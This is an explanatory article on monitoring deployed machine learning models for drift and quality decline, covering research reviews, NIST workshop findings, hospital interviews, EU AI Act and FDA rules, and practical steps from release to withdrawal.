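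A test in live use may still not show that a monitor helps. The evaluations mostly measured prediction accuracy, running speed and data quality, and rarely measured effects on users or the business. Some vendors give figures without describing an evaluation. Sentry, for instance, reports that more than 600 engineers at Anthropic use its tool and that teams resolve incidents 20% to 30% faster, but these figures don't show how many real faults the tool catches or how many of its alarms are false.

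Only two of the review's 94 sources covered monitoring of concept drift as such, while shifts in inputs and in predictions were among the most common targets. This is a concern because monitors without labels can't detect concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged. But the count exaggerates the neglect, because teams that compare predictions with labels will also see the errors that concept drift causes, and the review counts those comparisons separately, under predictive performance.

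Most tools also cover only part of a system. Naveed and colleagues divide a system into five layers: data preparation, the model, agent workflows, servers, and the application that uses the outputs. No source covered all five, and only eight covered four. Four layers would be enough for a system without agent workflows, such as a fraud filter, but most tools cover fewer. The missing layers matter because faults often start outside the model. At the Mayo Clinic, for example, a changed scan description stopped images from reaching an algorithm. The most commonly reported problem, cited by 31 sources, was difficulty in tracing a fault to its cause. Software mostly handles detection and alerts, and people still do most of the diagnosis.

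### Open questions from the NIST workshops

Practitioners raised similar concerns in three workshops at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws on those workshops and 87 papers, and sorts monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The table's last column gives an example of what each category might mean for a fraud filter.

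| Category | Question | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | The share of frauds it catches |
| Operational | Is its service consistent across its infrastructure? | The time it takes to score a payment |
| Human factors | Is it transparent to people, and are its outputs good? | Whether staff understand its alarms |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Thieves testing which payments get through |
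| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Whether its logs respect data protection law |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether some groups of customers lose access to card payments |

The report distinguishes gaps (neglected subjects), barriers (known obstacles) and open questions. It classes drift detection and the shortage of reliable labels as barriers, and the choice of baselines and thresholds as a gap. This gap is serious because nobody can tell how far quality has fallen without a baseline.

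How often to monitor and who should do it are open questions. Rao and colleagues report that participants asked whether a schedule or an event should trigger a check, whether "continuous" monitoring has to be continuous, and who should act once a problem is found. Their report does not answer these questions or set requirements.

The workshops produced a useful list of concerns, but we can't use it to rank them. The organisers took notes instead of recording the sessions, and they did not measure how often each problem occurs or how much damage it does. The workshops took place in April and May 2025 and concentrated on generative AI, so some of the concerns may be less relevant to a fraud filter.

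### Who monitors hospital models

Owens, Griffen and Damaraju (2025) interviewed 21 experts, mostly in the United States, for *Managing a "responsibility vacuum" in AI monitoring and governance in healthcare*. Ten were clinical informaticists, who run hospital data systems, and the rest were computer scientists, clinicians and specialists in law or ethics. Nearly all talked about drift or problems from poor data and modelling choices, but none described a well-resourced, structured programme for dealing with such problems.

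An informatics chief at a major academic hospital said that nobody had monitored anything five years earlier and that the first rule was to check at least once a year. A computer scientist described a laboratory system that produced wrong results for six months, until a researcher happened to notice that the data made no sense. The system was not an AI model, but many hospital models get their inputs from such systems.

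The interviewees tended to assign monitoring to somebody else. One machine learning researcher did not consider it a researcher's job and thought hospital IT departments were too overloaded to do it. Others doubted that doctors could do it. A legal expert compared relying on the doctor to sending every player off a football field except the goalkeeper.

Owens and colleagues argue that some of this neglect is strategic, because an institution may escape liability for harm it never knew about. That is plausible, but their interviews can't establish motives, because a hospital that lacked money and staff would leave the same tasks undone. The researchers found interviewees partly through personal contacts, and all of the interviewees did some academic research, so the study poorly represents small hospitals, where monitoring may well be worse.

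These sources are good evidence of what people do and worry about, but they can't show whether monitoring prevents harm. Suppose hospitals with monitors reported twice as many model failures as other hospitals. The monitors might have revealed failures that the other hospitals missed, or the hospitals with monitors might run more models. To measure the effect of monitoring, researchers would have to compare similar sites with and without a monitor, for example by switching monitors on at randomly chosen dates.

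### Legal duties in December 2026

Two articles of the EU AI Act deal directly with quality over time. Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have appropriate accuracy and robustness and to perform consistently throughout their lifetimes. Providers must state the accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions for use. If a system keeps learning after release, its provider must also limit the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Article 72 requires providers to monitor high-risk systems in proportion to their risks, and to collect and analyse performance data throughout the systems' lifetimes. Neither article sets a minimum accuracy or an interval between checks.

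The main high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were generally due to start on 2 August 2026, but the National Law Review reports that an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new starting dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for systems built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

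According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the delay covers most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III, which includes Article 15. Article 72 is in Chapter IX, so its date may not have moved. But it applies only to high-risk systems, which Chapter III defines, so it will probably have little practical effect before the later dates.

A bank's model that scores people's creditworthiness is on the Act's high-risk list, but the same entry exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so neither duty applies to a bank's fraud filter. Systems already on the market before the rules start to apply are also generally exempt until their design changes significantly. This could give a provider a reason to leave an ageing model unchanged.

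The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has guidance on predetermined change control plans for medical devices. In these plans, a maker describes the changes it expects to make to a model, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission. Plans are optional, and a maker that never updates its model doesn't need one even if the model's quality is falling, although the FDA's general rules for devices still apply. Owens and colleagues point out that the agency has limited jurisdiction over much of the AI in healthcare, which leaves a lot of monitoring to hospitals.

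### Evaluating the system as well as the model

To know how well its system is working, a team needs a research plan that covers the system's whole lifetime. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) identifies ten research gaps, the ninth of which concerns this problem. Most machine learning evaluation tests a model by itself during development. Little literature covers how to evaluate the whole system in its real setting, especially once it is in operation.

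The agenda divides the task into three properties. Reliability is good performance under expected conditions, and robustness is good performance when conditions differ somewhat from those expected. Resilience is the ability to perform or recover when something unexpected happens, and researchers have largely ignored it. For example, a fraud filter might be reliable on ordinary payments and robust to typing errors but unable to recover when a supplier changes its data format.

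The studies in the earlier sections support a sequence of steps from before release to withdrawal. Nobody has tested the whole sequence, and some steps have much better evidence than others.

### Before release

The first step is to test the model with added noise, because such tests can show whether noise causes errors and how much of it the model can tolerate. The team should base the noise on faults that its own sensors, forms and suppliers have produced, since robustness to one type of noise is little evidence of robustness to another.

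Noise tests don't show how often each condition will occur. The National Academies suggest defining scenarios, estimating the harm in each, and keeping the total risk acceptable for a range of possible frequencies. Suppose a car's camera system misses 1% of pedestrians in clear weather and 6% in heavy rain. If heavy rain could make up 5% to 30% of driving, the overall miss rate could be between 1.25% and 2.5%. The team should judge the system by the higher figure and give extra weight to misses in rain if collisions there are more serious.

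The next step is to replay dated records in chronological order to estimate how fast the model will lose quality without updates. This method takes the fewest resources, and the team can use the estimate to set its first retraining schedule.

The team should also test its monitor before relying on it. Naveed and colleagues recommend running monitors on past incidents or deliberately created faults. Before release, a bank could blank out one field in last year's records, or replay a month in which fraud patterns changed, and measure how long the monitor takes to raise an alarm.

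### At release

A new model should first run silently alongside current practice. It receives live inputs and makes predictions, but nobody acts on them. *Clinical predictive artificial intelligence evaluation* (Fosset, Pensier and colleagues, 2026), a review of trial designs for hospital models, includes silent testing among the checks before release. Tests on stored data can miss problems that appear in live use. The review describes an eye-screening system that had matched specialists in a large study of past images, but in clinics in Thailand, poor lighting and slow internet connections led it to reject images or time out.

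Silent running also gives the team a clean baseline for later comparisons, because the model can't yet influence the outcomes. The team may not be able to get one once the model is in use.

The review's worked example uses a seven-day silent test, which is long enough to find missing inputs and crashes but usually too short to measure accuracy. If a hospital admits 100 patients a day and 2% develop sepsis, a week has only about 14 cases. A model that catches 11 of them has an estimated sensitivity of 79%, but the true value could plausibly be from about 50% to 95%. The silent period should last until the team has enough outcomes to estimate accuracy as precisely as it needs.

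Before the model goes live, the team should also state in writing which measures it will track, on which groups of cases, and what value of each will trigger action. Otherwise, after a decline, the team may be tempted to decide that the new level is acceptable. Article 15 will require a declaration of accuracy for high-risk systems, and participants in the NIST workshops asked for thresholds that trigger a review. The team needs more than a single overall figure, because calibration can worsen before ranking ability does, as in one of Kopanitsa's hospital systems, and averages can hide a failure in a small group.

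### In use

After deployment, the most important routine is to label a random sample of recent cases, because no monitor without labels can detect every kind of concept drift. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking both the cases that a monitor has flagged and those it hasn't. The same applies to the model's own alarms, since a bank that checks only the payments its fraud filter flagged will find false alarms but not the frauds the filter missed.

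The team can sample flagged cases more heavily as long as it corrects for this afterwards. Suppose a filter flags 200 of a month's 10,000 payments. The bank checks 100 flagged payments and finds 40 false alarms, then checks 500 of the others and finds 5 missed frauds. Scaling each group up to its full size gives about 80 false alarms and 98 missed frauds for the month, an error rate of about 1.8%. Pooling the 600 checked payments without this correction would give 7.5%.

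How often to audit depends on how long the organisation can tolerate an unnoticed decline. With an audit every three months, a sudden decline lasts six weeks on average before the next audit begins, and any delay in the labels adds to that. A bank might accept this delay for a model that sorts letters but not for one that blocks payments.

The second routine is to log missing and late inputs. Kopanitsa found an association between missing inputs and worse calibration, and the team can detect a missing input long before the correct answer arrives. The log should record when each input arrived and which version of the model used it. It would not show when a laboratory system delivers plausible but wrong values, so the team also needs simple checks on the values.

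A third routine is to keep a frozen reference model, an old version that runs silently on the same inputs as the current one. Comparing the two, much as Lazaridou and colleagues compared language models, helps the team narrow down the cause of a change in measured errors:

| Current model | Frozen model | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | Worse | Drift that the updates have corrected |
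| Worse | Steady | A faulty update |
| Worse | Worse | Harder cases, noisier labels, a shared input fault, or drift that the updates have not corrected |

The comparison has limits. If the current fraud filter blocks a payment, nobody learns whether the frozen one would have been right to approve it. Teams that use a hosted language model may also find that the provider has withdrawn the old version. They could use a model they run themselves as the reference, but it would not show how much the provider's model had changed.

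A model that changes outcomes distorts the measurement of its own quality. In the earlier sepsis example, early treatment cut the share of alarms that looked right from 40% to 20%. If the hospital withholds the alarm for 100 flagged patients, chosen at random over a longer period, about 40 of them will develop sepsis, which gives the correct figure of 40% with a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

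It also means about 20 patients get sepsis that an alarm would have prevented. Once a hospital has good evidence that the alarms help, withholding them is hard to justify. An untouched group is easier to defend while the benefit is still uncertain, or when staff could not follow up every alarm anyway. When a bank approves a small random share of the payments it would have blocked, the cost is mostly money.

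Fosset and colleagues describe a gentler option, the stepped-wedge trial. Every site starts without the model, and the sites switch to it one after another at random dates. During the trial, researchers can compare sites that have the model with sites that don't, which separates its effect from general trends. In one such trial, combining predictions of death with prompts to doctors increased conversations with high-risk cancer patients about their goals for care. But when the trial ends, every site has the model and no comparison group is left. A hospital that needs new evidence years later could introduce a corrected version the same way.

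### At each update

The old and new versions should process the same cases before the new one takes over. Comparing the old version's errors last month with the new version's errors this month would mix the effect of the update with any change in the cases.

A paired comparison also needs far fewer labels. Suppose an update raises the error rate from 5% to 6% by introducing errors on 2% of payments and correcting them on 1%. If both versions score the same payments, only the 3% that exactly one version gets wrong affect the comparison. About 2,350 labelled payments then give an 80% chance of detecting the rise, compared with the 8,100 per version that a staged release needs. The reduction is smaller when the two versions' outputs differ more often.

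A paired test can compare the accuracy of two versions' predictions, but not the consequences of those predictions. Doctors can act on only one version's alarm for a given patient, so finding out which version leads to fewer deaths requires a trial.

Fosset and colleagues describe a hypothetical update under a change control plan. Three months after release, a sepsis model's calibration gets worse for patients aged 70 and over. The hospital turns off alerts for that group and finds that a change in workflow has altered the timing of the inputs. Engineers then recalibrate the model, test it silently for a week and turn the alerts back on. Turning off alerts for only the affected group is sensible. Recalibration seems questionable, though, because it can't restore information that now arrives too late. If somebody later corrects the timing, the recalibration will itself cause errors. The hospital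 should first try to repair the inputs.

Updating a model can also make its monitor outdated. The new model may have a different normal error rate and spread of scores, so the old thresholds may cause false alarms or miss real declines. Naveed and colleagues therefore recommend reviewing baselines and thresholds whenever a model or its data supply changes.

### Withdrawal

Fosset and colleagues recommend that organisations decide in advance what would lead them to withdraw a model, such as signs of harm or a bottleneck in staff work. After a fundamental change, such as a new definition of the disease, they would pause the model and require a full trial before it is used again.

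The best limit depends on what the model's errors cost, and a large fall in quality doesn't always justify withdrawing the model. Only about 8% of the earlier fraud filter's alarms were right once fraud had become rarer. If following up an alarm costs €10 and catching a fraud saves €200, the filter saves more than it costs as long as more than 5% of its alarms are right. At 8% it is still worth keeping, unless a simpler rule or a newer model would do better.

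Other reasons for withdrawal have little to do with accuracy. A supplier may stop providing an essential input, or the last person who understands the model may leave. One hospital informaticist told Owens and colleagues in an interview that keeping people was the hardest part, because junior engineers learn the system and then take better-paid jobs. If nobody can investigate an alarm, it makes sense to withdraw the model until somebody can.

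### Cost, privacy, late labels and incentives

Several participants in the NIST workshops named cost as a barrier to monitoring. Logging missing inputs is cheap because the software already has the information, but labels cost more. Checking 250 payments at five minutes each takes about 21 hours, which a bank can probably afford every month. Having specialists read 250 extra CT scans may be too expensive for a small hospital. It makes sense to spend in proportion to the possible harm, and Fosset and colleagues would require no trial for low-risk models that have passed outside validation and perform steadily. Paperwork also adds to the cost. One workshop participant said organisations can take months to approve even studies that are exempt from full ethical review.

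Monitoring can also threaten privacy. Rao and colleagues note that the times and details of a user's activity can help outsiders identify them even when the log contains no name, and that contracts with business customers may forbid sharing logs. A team can reduce the risk by storing scores, model versions and flags for missing fields instead of full records, and by sharing only totals between sites. But these measures limit what the team can investigate later, as Anthropic's engineers found in 2025. Some organisations could ask a small, random group of users for permission to keep full records, although the people who agree may not be typical.

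Late labels are harder to deal with because paying more doesn't always get them sooner. A radiologist can label an X-ray today, but the team has to wait 90 days to confirm that a patient survived that long. It should compare each outcome with the original prediction, made by the model version in use at the time. Until the outcomes arrive, it has to rely on substitutes such as early outcomes, input checks or estimates based on the model's confidence. Naveed and colleagues recommend checking these substitutes against the true labels when they become available. A team that does this every month will learn how far it can trust each substitute, though one that has been reliable may fail after a new kind of change.

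Weak incentives are probably the biggest obstacle. An organisation that looks for failures and finds them has to pay for repairs and perhaps accept liability. One workshop participant said that vendors have little reason to build monitoring unless customers will pay for it. Legal duties should help eventually, but most of the EU's high-risk rules will not apply for at least a year. Until then, buyers can use their contracts to require quality limits, access to logs and notice of model changes.

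Making one person answerable for each model would also help. An informaticist interviewed by Owens and colleagues proposed copying the rules for US hospital laboratories, which must validate tests locally even after FDA approval and appoint a director to oversee them. Fosset and colleagues go further and want a team with five roles, from a clinician to a patient representative. A large academic hospital could staff such a team, but a small clinic probably can't, so it will have to share a monitoring service with others or trust the vendor.
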